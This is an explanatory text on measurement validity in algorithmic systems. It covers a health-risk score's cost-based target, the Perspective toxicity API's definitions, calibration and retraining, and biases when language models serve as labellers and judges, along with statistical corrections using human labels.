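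They worked with a large academic hospital and studied the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score every year. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, while those above the 55th were referred to their own doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

The construct was the patient's need for care, on the assumption that the neediest patients would benefit most. But the target variable was the patient's total medical costs in the coming year. The software predicted these costs from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medication and past costs, and did not use race.

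The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients' subsequent costs averaged $5,147 and white patients' $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who compared predicted with actual costs, even separately by race, would have found little wrong.

The picture changed when Obermeyer and colleagues looked at health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. The researchers' test for bias was whether Black and white patients with the same score R had the same average outcome Y:

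E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

This roughly holds if Y is cost, but not if Y is the number of chronic conditions.

The number of recorded conditions is itself a proxy for health, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9), so the count may understate the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues also checked blood pressure and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The gap is therefore unlikely to come only from differences in diagnosis.

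The target variable explained this result. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. The difference was $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

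Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one patient's care will cost $9,000 next year and the other's will cost $7,200, because the second has trouble getting to appointments. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient as less needy.

### Which checks would have exposed the problem

The table applies some of the validity checks that Jacobs and Wallach describe, along with the accuracy test the software passed.

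| Check | Likely result for the cost-based score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on costs | Good for both groups |
| Face | Good, since patients with high scores generally are ill |
| Content | Poor, since costs depend on access to care as well as illness |
| Convergent | Good against other cost-based scores, but poor against health measures within racial groups |
| Predictive | Good overall, but Black patients are sicker than white patients with the same score |
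| Consequential | Poor, since healthier white patients get places ahead of sicker Black patients |

The content check requires no new data. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. In Messick's terms, differences in access to care are construct-irrelevant variance. Anyone who wrote down "cost measures need" and asked what else affects cost could have spotted the problem before training a model.

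Comparing the software with its competitors would have been less useful, because any agreement among them would have been about costs. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, it also judged accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

The predictive check works only if someone runs it separately by race. Sicker patients tend to cost more, so the scores would predict health reasonably well across all patients.

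Jacobs and Wallach also see a failure of discriminant validity in the fact that only 18% of the selected patients were Black. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and so were overrepresented among those selected. The health data show that their share should have been higher.

### Replacing the target variable

Obermeyer and colleagues first ran a simulation to estimate how much higher the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile of risk scores would be if patients on either side of that threshold were equally ill. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until illness was equal, and the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

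A retrained model might not reach that figure, because the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which a model would have to predict. The researchers therefore also trained three models on the hospital's data, each with a different target variable, and tested them on a held-out third of the data. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

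| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among the patients selected. The selected group then accounted for less of the total spending, which matters because the programme was partly meant to save money. But the group's share of avoidable costs, which such programmes mainly aim to reduce, hardly changed.

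A count of chronic conditions also differs from need, because it can give a mild condition the same weight as a severe one. The sickest patients may not benefit most, since some may be too ill for extra appointments to help much. Obermeyer and colleagues show that the cost target fits the stated purpose badly, but they do not test whether patients chosen by the health target would gain more from the programme.

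Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of risk scores, keeping each band's enrolment rate the same, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference is not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions within each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

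The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is strong evidence that the problem was not peculiar to one hospital and that the target variable caused most of it.

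### Arrests and teacher scores

COMPAS has a similar problem, because it counts only new arrests within two years as reoffending. Suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two districts commit another crime, but police arrest half of them in one district and a quarter in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 10% and 5%, and a model trained on them will predict twice the risk for people in the first district. Auditors of the health software could use blood tests, but nobody has a comparable record of crimes that led to no arrest.

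*Value-added models*, which estimate a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores, have a different weakness. Their scores can be unstable, which an auditor can see from only two years of results. The teacher Tim Clifford scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Jacobs and Wallach also mention Sarah Wysocki, who got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. Both cases come from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, and neither shows how common such cases are.

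### The Perspective API

In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the Perspective API, a free online service that gave any short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. It grew out of a collaboration with Wikimedia in which Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, used crowdworkers' labels to train a classifier to find personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. They tested the classifier against the target variable by measuring how many crowdworkers' combined judgement it could match.

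By 2021 the service was handling 500 million requests a day, according to a Jigsaw press release. One publisher quoted there, Cofina Media, said it had reduced human moderation by 60% and that the quality of comments had improved. Jigsaw presumably picked satisfied customers to quote, but sorting comments for moderators was the kind of work the service suited best.

Researchers used it for much more. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it.

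| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to test against labelled data | 83 |
| Evaluating the output of language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering data used to train language models | 29 |
| The subject of a critique | 18 |

Of these papers, 140 used Perspective as an instrument rather than studying it. The categories reflect the judgement of one rater, the paper's first author. A language model used as a check assigned the same category about 80% of the time, and the author changed three labels after reviewing the disagreements.

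Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should build and govern the instruments they depend on, so their paper concentrates on what went wrong. They acknowledge that it may not reflect cases where Perspective worked well.

### How "and" became "or"

Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity, which the bus-fare site also uses, required a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions for raters joined the two parts with "or", so a comment that met either one counted as toxic.

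Suppose 20 of 100 comments are rude, 15 are likely to drive people away, and 10 are both. Under the public definition, which requires both properties, 10 comments are toxic, but under the looser rule, which requires only one, 25 are (20 + 15 − 10). A user who relies on the public definition will misunderstand what the scores measure.

Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate how many labels this changed. Google did not use the looser wording in all of its labelling work. Raters for *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* saw the "and" version. Jigsaw never fully documented how it collected Perspective's training labels, so outsiders cannot work out how large the effect was.

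The second half of the definition may also be wrong about how people behave. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. Toxic conversations on Twitter also tend to attract more replies. These findings make it risky to validate toxicity labels by counting departures from a whole site, because toxic comments may still drive some readers away while others stay to argue. A better test would track whether the people a comment was aimed at leave.

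Perspective also gave scores for threats, insults, identity attacks, profanity and severe toxicity. Jigsaw defined each in a sentence, but did not say how they related to overall toxicity or whether together they covered all of it. Someone checking the content validity of the toxicity score would therefore not have known what the score was supposed to cover.

The service scored each text without the conversation around it, although the experiments with parent comments had shown that context can change raters' labels. It also scored only the first 501 characters, a limit not mentioned in its documentation. A long post that turned abusive in the last paragraph would have been scored only on its opening.

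### What a score of 0.9 meant

Jigsaw normalised the Perspective API's scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. In most discussions far fewer are, so a score of 0.9 does not generally mean a 90% chance that a comment is toxic, although it looks like one.

If the scores were accurate probabilities on that balanced dataset, a score of 0.9 would mean odds of 9 to 1 that a text is toxic. Since toxic and non-toxic texts were equally common, this score must be 9 times as common among toxic texts as among non-toxic ones. If only 2% of comments on a forum are toxic, the odds before seeing the score are 2 to 98. Multiplying by 9 gives 18 to 98, or a probability of about 16% that a comment with this score is toxic.

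| Share of toxic comments on the site | Probability of toxicity at a score of 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 21% | 50% |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 16% |

The calculation also assumes that the forum's toxic and non-toxic comments resemble those in the balanced dataset. The operators of a real site would have to check the figures against their own labelled comments.

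A moderator who only wants to read the worst comments first can ignore the conversion, because it does not change their order. It matters to a researcher who counts every comment scoring above a threshold as toxic and reports the total. Jigsaw offered guidance on thresholds, but Hartmann and colleagues write that researchers chose them study by study, often without reporting or justifying the choice.

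### The same text with a new score

Jigsaw regularly retrained Perspective, but did not announce every update or let users choose an older version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of these updates by resubmitting old texts.

Pozzobon and colleagues began with RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each cut into an opening and a continuation. Researchers give a language model the opening, let it write the rest, and have Perspective score the result. The published scores dated from before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the openings in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed in the other direction. They describe this as a 49%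 fall, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but a fall from 21,744 to 11,676 is 46%.

Many of the changes were improvements. The score for the opening "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The newer version also gave high scores to some openings with swear words inside longer words, which the old version had missed. The newer version was probably more valid, at least for such texts, even though retraining made the scores less repeatable.

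The way the dataset was built probably exaggerates the fall. Its creators took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the old score range, so high-scoring sentences make up a far larger share of the dataset than of ordinary web text. Some of those sentences, like the one about the football club, had high scores only because the old version wrongly scored them as toxic. Any new version that made different mistakes would have lowered many of these scores. The 46% fall therefore does not mean that Perspective would have found 46% less toxicity in a random sample of web pages.

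The effect on comparisons between language models was smaller but still a problem. HELM, a benchmark that compares language models on many tests, scored each model's text only when it added the model. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text of all 37 models in April 2023, about six months after HELM's launch. The share of text rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

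Many of the changes in rank reflect tiny differences. Another OpenAI model's figure stayed at 10.1%, but the model fell three places because other models' figures had changed. The least toxic models stayed near the top, so someone choosing between them would have lost little by using the old table. However, the old table would have been an unreliable basis for claiming that one mid-table model was less toxic than another.

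Retraining Perspective can also make a new method for reducing toxicity look better than it is. Researchers often score their own model's output but copy the scores of older methods from earlier papers. If Perspective has since begun to give the same text lower scores, the comparison favours the new method. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of one recent method, UDDIA. They took the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, then averaged these across prompts. The average fell from 33.2% to 23.6% for the same text. They recommend that researchers rescore all texts at the same time and report the date.

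### Measuring incivility with a toxicity score

Another problem arises when researchers use a toxicity score to measure something other than toxicity. In one study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Gervais, Dye and Chin compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress with human judgements of political incivility. They tried every threshold, and the highest F1 score was 0.33.

F1 combines precision P and recall R in one figure:

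F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An F1 of 0.33 could mean that precision and recall are both about a third, or that the scores identify 80% of the uncivil tweets but only 21% of the flagged tweets are uncivil. F1 also depends on how common incivility is. If a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, flagging every tweet would give an F1 of 0.33 without measuring incivility at all.

The result is good evidence against using Perspective to measure incivility in Congress. It is weaker evidence about whether Perspective measures toxicity, because a politician can be uncivil in polite language, for example by questioning an opponent's loyalty. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, compared Perspective's scores with people's ratings of civility in news and also found toxicity models inadequate for measuring incivility.

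Hartmann and colleagues accept the use of a proxy in some cases, as when studies used Perspective's identity-attack score to look for hate speech and said openly that the two differ. The worst cases were papers that studied hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models but reported toxicity scores as the answer without mentioning the difference. The researchers in these cases applied Jigsaw's instrument to a construct it was not built to measure.

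### Bias, and what outsiders can find out about it

Jigsaw itself found and published one of Perspective's best-known faults. In its early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" got high toxicity scores because they named an identity. Jigsaw then ran a public competition to reduce such errors. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* describes a public dataset of comments labelled for toxicity and identity, and the Perspective API website offers tools for measuring and reducing unintended bias. Google researchers also ran the experiment on raters' identities.

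Hartmann and colleagues call this openness rare among commercial providers. They also credit Jigsaw with publishing descriptions of its models and responding to researchers' feedback. They warn that the amount of criticism doesn't prove Perspective was worse than its closed competitors, because nobody has comparable evidence about them. In one test on real Twitter data, Perspective was very poor at finding hate speech but did better than the academic models.

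Problems remained after Jigsaw updated the model. In *Critical Perspectives*, Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins wrote deliberately difficult test sentences and found serious shortcomings in several categories. Other researchers cited by Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs too often and rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

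Outsiders could demonstrate such differences by submitting texts and comparing the scores. They could also change a single word, such as "gay" in "I am a gay man", and see how the score changed. This shows which word affects the score, but not why the model treats it that way. Perspective might have flagged African American English because of who the raters were, how they were instructed, or which comments Jigsaw collected. Each cause would need a different remedy, and Jigsaw did not publish enough about its raters and data for outsiders to tell which was responsible.

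Obermeyer and colleagues could go further because they had the health software's inputs, its target variable and the patients' later outcomes. They trained new models with other targets and saw the bias shrink. They could not determine why the health system spent less on Black patients, but they suggest poverty, difficulty travelling to appointments, mistrust of doctors and discrimination. In an experiment they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a white one, which supports part of this explanation.

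### One instrument that labels, filters and grades

Perspective's errors were harder to notice when researchers used it at several stages of the same work. They used its scores to label datasets, to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and to grade the finished models' output.

The invented site with 1,000 comments shows what can go wrong. Its labelling procedure marks 80 of the 100 toxic comments and 120 friendly ones. Suppose a developer removes the marked comments and trains a language model on the rest, and that the model writes comments like those in its training data.

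| | Trained on all 1,000 comments | Trained on the 800 that pass the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic output according to the procedure | 20% | 0% |
| Toxic output under the site's definition | 10% | 2.5% |
| Friendly swearing in the output | 12% | 0% |

The filter reduces toxic output from 10% to 2.5%. But measured toxicity falls to zero, because the procedure still misses the 20 contemptuous comments that got through. It also counts the loss of friendly swearing as an improvement. Checking the result with a second classifier trained on the procedure's labels would reproduce both errors.

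If the friendly comments that are filtered out come mainly from one community, the language model will also learn less about how people in that community talk. Hartmann and colleagues report that such filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English and LGBTQ-related text. They argue that this makes models worse at understanding these communities, and that the problem cannot be detected by grading the models with Perspective.

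The reasoning behind this loop is sound, but nobody knows how large its effect is in real models. Hartmann and colleagues say their account of it rests on qualitative evidence and their survey of papers. Retraining may weaken the loop slightly, since a later version of Perspective can catch some mistakes that an earlier version made as a filter. A more reliable way to break the loop is to have people label samples of the removed text and the model's output without seeing Perspective's scores. Their labels would also need validating, but would be less likely to contain the same errors as the scores.

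### The closure

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the Perspective API will remain active until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced, there is less demand for a separate toxicity tool, and Jigsaw is turning to new challenges. It offers no direct help with moving to another service, but mentions that Perspective has inspired other tools.

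After the Perspective API closes, no one will be able to repeat the rescoring by Pozzobon and colleagues, which required the original texts, saved by other researchers, and a working service to score them. Readers who doubt a published Perspective score will no longer be able to check it by resubmitting the text.

Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The release contains record identifiers instead of the texts, partly to respect the datasets' licences, so users must get the texts from the original sources. Hartmann and colleagues have also asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and its instructions for raters. With the archive alone, researchers can still compare Perspective's past scores with new human labels for the same texts, but they cannot test how changing a word in a text affects its score.

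## Language models as labellers

Many researchers who used the Perspective API will replace it with a language model. They can give the model the same definition of toxicity and the same answer options that human raters had. This keeps the definition but changes the measurement procedure, because the raters were part of that procedure. Evidence that the raters' labels are valid therefore doesn't show that the model's labels are valid.

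Reliability is the easiest property to check. Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, label about 60,000 news comments twice, and only 2.4% of the labels changed. Validity is harder to check, and most researchers assess it by comparing the model's labels with people's.

### The case in their favour

Recent models often do well on that comparison. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per study. The three researchers and 13 language models labelled the texts using the same written instructions. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most with each other, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven studies, the researchers' average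 was 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

The models also did worse on the texts that people disagreed about. In the first group of studies, they matched one person's label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, but 66% of the time when those two disagreed. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions with clearer rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models improved too. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguous texts and instructions cause much of the disagreement, so researchers shouldn't automatically favour the human label when a model's label differs.

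The comparison includes only three people, who had no training for the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. GPT-5.5 also helped to write the instructions, which may have favoured the models.

Still, human labels can certainly be wrong. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset about what sentences reveal of their speakers, an expert reviewed cases where people's labels and a model's differed. When people had marked an attribute, they were nearly always right, but they had often found only about half of the sentences that deserved the mark. One they missed was "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which the model correctly took as a sign of a vegetarian speaker. (The expert reviewed mainly disagreements, so people probably miss less than half overall.)

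Models also save labelling work. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), the best model's agreement with people was 0.794, compared with 0.872 between people. Checking the model's labels took people about 65% less time than labelling from scratch. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts commented on a few cases where the models disagreed. The models used the comments to revise the labelling instructions, and the revised instructions worked better than ones that experts had written by hand.

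All of these figures pool the texts, so they show only how often a model and people disagree. Researchers usually want labels to compare some texts with others, and for that it also matters which texts the model and people disagree on.

### The word "you"

Yue and Vance examined one such comparison, whether comments become more toxic deeper in a discussion. A comment that starts a thread has a reply depth of 0, a reply to it has a depth of 1, and so on. They used 1,251,487 comments from the Civil Comments archive and gave Haiku the same question, definitions and four possible answers that the crowd raters had. They measured the trend as the average change in the percentage of toxic comments per level of depth.

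| Labeller | Non-toxic comments flagged, no "you" | Non-toxic comments flagged, four or more | Trend, in percentage points per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 12% | 51% | +0.93 |
| A single crowd rater | 6% | 10% | −0.08 |
| Majority of crowd raters | – | – | −0.12 |

People address each other more as a thread goes on. Among comments that most raters didn't call toxic, 23% of those that start a thread contain "you" or a related word such as "your" or "yourself", compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. A labeller that mistakes these words for toxicity will find more toxicity in deep replies. Haiku's trend adds 4.7 percentage points to the toxicity rate over five levels of replies, in an archive where the crowd calls 7.6% of comments toxic.

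Comments that say "you" might also differ in other ways, such as containing more arguments. To isolate the word's effect, Yue and Vance took a sample of 60,668 comments and changed second-person words to third-person ones in the 24,116 that had any. Haiku had labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Across the sample, the rewriting reduced the gap between Haiku's trend and the crowd's from 1.23 points per level to 0.40. The gap disappeared when they compared only comments within the same thread. Replacing "they" with "you" in non-toxic replies raised the share that Haiku flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%.

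The bus-fare comment contains "you" twice. For non-toxic comments with two such words, the rewriting lowered the share flagged by 8.7 points.

No human raters scored the rewritten comments, and changing a pronoun can make a comment less toxic. "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" insults the person addressed, whereas the version with "they" is about someone else. No crowd rater called the original toxic, but many readers would probably agree with Haiku. However, if deeper replies contained more insults that the crowd had missed, raters who saw the conversation should have noticed them. A separate group labelled 9,903 of the replies with the parent comment visible, and in their ratings toxicity fell slightly with depth, by 0.13 points per level.

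For those replies, Haiku's trend was +1.92 when it was also shown the parent comment. Across all replies, showing Haiku the parent comment widened the gap between its trend and the crowd's from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, even though the parent makes clear that "you" is just part of a reply. The pronoun also explained less of the gap. Where the reply or its parent addressed someone, rewriting both comments removed only a quarter of it. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself widened the gap by 0.26 points, and letting it reason at length before answering widened it by 0.83 points.

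Haiku flags far more comments than the crowd does, so Yue and Vance also compared seven models after setting each to flag as many comments as the crowd. All seven flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none. The false rise was smaller, at 0.18 to 0.49 points per level for six models and indistinguishable from zero for Google's Gemma.

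Haiku also over-flagged "you" on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, by 2.9 to 7.8 points, but mostly not by enough to create a false rise. It did not over-flag the word in chatbot conversations. All the texts were in English, and the only commercial models tested were Haiku and the larger Sonnet.

### How errors create a trend

Let t be the share of comments at a given depth that people call toxic. Suppose a model flags a share a of those comments and, wrongly, a share b of the others. In total it flags

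s = a·t + b·(1 − t) = b + (a − b)·t

If a fraction t of comments is toxic, and the model flags a fraction a of the toxic comments and b of the non-toxic ones, then it flags a fraction s = b + (a − b)t of all comments. When a and b are the same at every depth, the b term cancels out when we compare depths, and any difference in t is multiplied by a − b, which is less than 1 for an imperfect model. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.05, a rise in toxicity from 10% to 16% looks like a rise from 12.5% to 17%, so 6 points become 4.5. Uniform errors therefore shrink a trend, but they cannot reverse it if a is greater than b, and they cannot create one if t is flat.

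This changes if b depends on depth. In an example from Yue and Vance, 10% of comments are toxic at every depth and the model finds 80% of them. It wrongly flags 5% of the non-toxic comments at depth 0, and one percentage point more at each further level. For every 1,000 comments, this gives:

| Depth | Toxic comments | Toxic comments flagged | Non-toxic comments flagged | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
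| 0 | 100 | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | 72 | 152 |
| 6 | 100 | 80 | 99 | 179 |

The flagged share rises from 12.5% to 17.9%, or 0.9 points per level, although toxicity does not rise at all.

In the sample used for the rewriting, Haiku flagged 65% of the toxic comments and 19% of the others, so a − b is about 0.46. If its errors had been uniform, the crowd's trend of −0.12 would have shrunk to about −0.06. Yue and Vance calculate that the rise in false positives with depth accounts for 90% of the difference between the crowd's −0.12 and Haiku's +0.93.

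The textbook correction for labelling errors divides the observed trend by a − b. This undoes the shrinkage from uniform errors, but here it more than doubles the false rise, from +0.93 to +2.02. A more useful check is to compute the trend using only comments that people call non-toxic. If the errors are unrelated to depth, this trend should be flat. It was +0.01 points per level for a single rater and +1.02 for Haiku.

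### What a kappa of 0.9 leaves open

Cohen's kappa depends on how many comments two labellers disagree about, but not on where those comments appear in a conversation. Suppose a model flags exactly as many of the 1.25 million comments as the crowd calls toxic, and reaches a kappa of 0.9, which most researchers would consider excellent. It still disagrees with the crowd on about 1.4% of comments, wrongly flagging roughly 8,800 and missing another 8,800.

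If the wrongly flagged comments are as deep in their threads as possible and the missed ones as shallow as possible, the estimated trend is +1.65 points per level. The opposite arrangement gives −1.30. Yue and Vance prove that practically any value in between is possible, so a kappa of 0.9 is not enough to tell whether toxicity rises or falls with depth.

These are extreme cases, and real labellers with high agreement did better. In six of the seven sets of comments that Yue and Vance studied, labellers with a higher kappa tended to have a smaller distortion, and no labeller with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed a trend. Haiku's kappa was about 0.25, well below the 0.43 of a single rater, so a researcher would have seen a warning sign in an ordinary validation. But kappa was a poor guide for choosing among the seven language models, because the two that agreed best with the crowd had the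 largest false rises. A researcher interested in depth would learn more by checking agreement separately at each depth.

### Correcting results with human labels

Researchers can also keep a model's labels and use a random sample of human labels to correct the final result. In the simplest version of a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call *prediction-powered inference*, the corrected share of toxic comments is

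share the model flags overall − (share the model flags in the sample − share people call toxic in the sample)

Suppose a model flags 12% of 100,000 comments as toxic, and people label 1,000 of those comments, chosen at random. In this sample, the model flags 130 comments and people call 90 toxic, with 80 comments in both groups. The model's figure is therefore 4 percentage points too high in the sample (13% rather than 9%). Subtracting 4 points from 12% gives a corrected estimate of 8% for all 100,000 comments.

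The human labels alone would give 9%. The sample happened to contain slightly more flagged comments than the whole collection (13% against 12%), and the correction adjusts for that. The correction also narrows the 95% confidence interval from ±1.8 points to ±1.5, about as much as 380 more human labels would have. But if the model had wrongly flagged 140 comments in the sample instead of 50, the interval would be ±2.3, wider than without the model. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the model's labels less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

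To correct a trend, researchers can adjust each comment's label and then run their usual analysis. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version *design-based supervised learning*. The adjusted label is

g + (R/π)·(Y − g)

where g is the predicted probability that people would call the comment toxic, Y is the human label, π is the comment's chance of entering the human sample, and R is 1 if it did and 0 otherwise. Take a toxic comment with g = 0.3 and π = 0.01. If nobody labels it, its adjusted value is 0.3. If it enters the sample, the value is 0.3 + 0.7/0.01 = 70.3. This looks absurd for a label, but 99 chances in 100 of 0.3 and one of 70.3 average to exactly 1, the correct value. The errors therefore cancel on average even if they follow the structure of a conversation. The need for some such correction is clear from a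 simulation by Egami and colleagues, in which labels were 90% accurate but uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

Yue and Vance's own method, Threadsafe, uses the same kind of correction but is more likely to sample comments that strongly affect the trend, such as those far from the average depth, and comments whose human labels are hard to predict. In simulated audits, 1,000 human labels gave a typical interval of ±0.54 points per level, narrow enough to rule out Haiku's rise. With 250 labels, the interval was ±1.34, which was too wide to do so. Even with 8,000 labels, the interval (±0.16) was too wide to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no trend.

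These methods need a random sample. If raters skip the comments they find hardest, those comments may differ from the rest in toxicity. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, found that when the chance of a label being missing depends on its value, every method gives biased results, including one that uses only the human labels. They also warn against training the model on the same labels that later correct it, because its errors then look smaller than they are and the intervals are too narrow.

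Statistical correction can also hide real effects. For *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses that researchers might plausibly investigate. Even the best models' labels led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses. Corrections brought false discoveries down to the expected rate, but the share of real effects missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a valid confidence interval based on a few hundred human labels will be too wide to detect a small effect. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone kept false discoveries to around 10%. They treated human labels as the truth, so some of the models' "errors" may be cases that Nakamura and colleagues would call ambiguous.

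All these corrections share that assumption. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) explicitly defines its target as the average human label. On the invented site with 1,000 comments, the procedure marks 200 as toxic, but only 100 are toxic by the site's definition. If people had produced those labels, a perfect correction would return 20% instead of 10%.

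The target also depends on how many people label each comment. When Yue and Vance used all of a comment's raters, replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as replies to other comments. With one rater per comment, the figure was 1.63, and a researcher who collects one human label per comment will be estimating this second figure, even if the correction works well.

Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range when some texts have no single right label. If 50 of 1,000 comments could reasonably get either label, and 70 of the others are toxic, the toxic share is between 7% and 12%, depending on how the 50 are labelled. The range reflects this ambiguity, but someone still has to decide which comments are ambiguous.

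### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models, called *judges* in this role, to grade other models' answers for qualities such as fluency, accuracy or safety. The 2025 critique *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* argues that researchers adopted judges before they had good evidence of the judges' validity. The usual evidence is convergent, meaning that a judge's scores correlate with human scores. But people often score answers using vague instructions, and researchers may give the judge different ones.

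For example, the human raters for SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, compared five summaries at a time and scored the fluency of individual sentences from 1 to 5. One later study wrote its own definition of fluency and had a language model score it from 1 to 3. Another gave the model no definition and asked it for a score from 1 to 10 or a choice between two summaries. Correlations between the models' judgements and the human scores are hard to interpret because the procedures have little in common beyond the word "fluency".

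The critique also draws on experiments in which judges confused fluency with relevance, preferred answers from models of their own family, or accepted unsafe text as harmless after someone added an apology. It is a position paper that selects its examples, many involving older models. It also acknowledges that judges could spare people from reading traumatic material.

A valid judge should change its verdict when an edit changes the construct, and keep it otherwise. Haiku failed the second requirement when a new pronoun changed its label. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both requirements on seven judges that decided whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Three people checked which edits really changed a claim. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits, such as new formatting, but changed it after only 31.9%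 of the relevant ones. They changed it more often when a claim about one river basin became a claim about all basins than when "may improve" became "improves".

This resembles the causal account of validity, in which a change in the attribute should change the score. But the figure of 31.9% depends partly on the set-up. Chen and colleagues turned graded scores into verdicts using a cut-off that was strict enough to keep verdicts stable under irrelevant edits. If a judge lowered its score slightly, but not past the cut-off, it counted as missing the change.

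Whether an edit is irrelevant depends on the construct. Judges often favour long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that removing this preference made a judge worse at picking out the best SummEval summaries, because the human raters also tended to score longer summaries higher. Removing it helped only where the human standard did not favour length.

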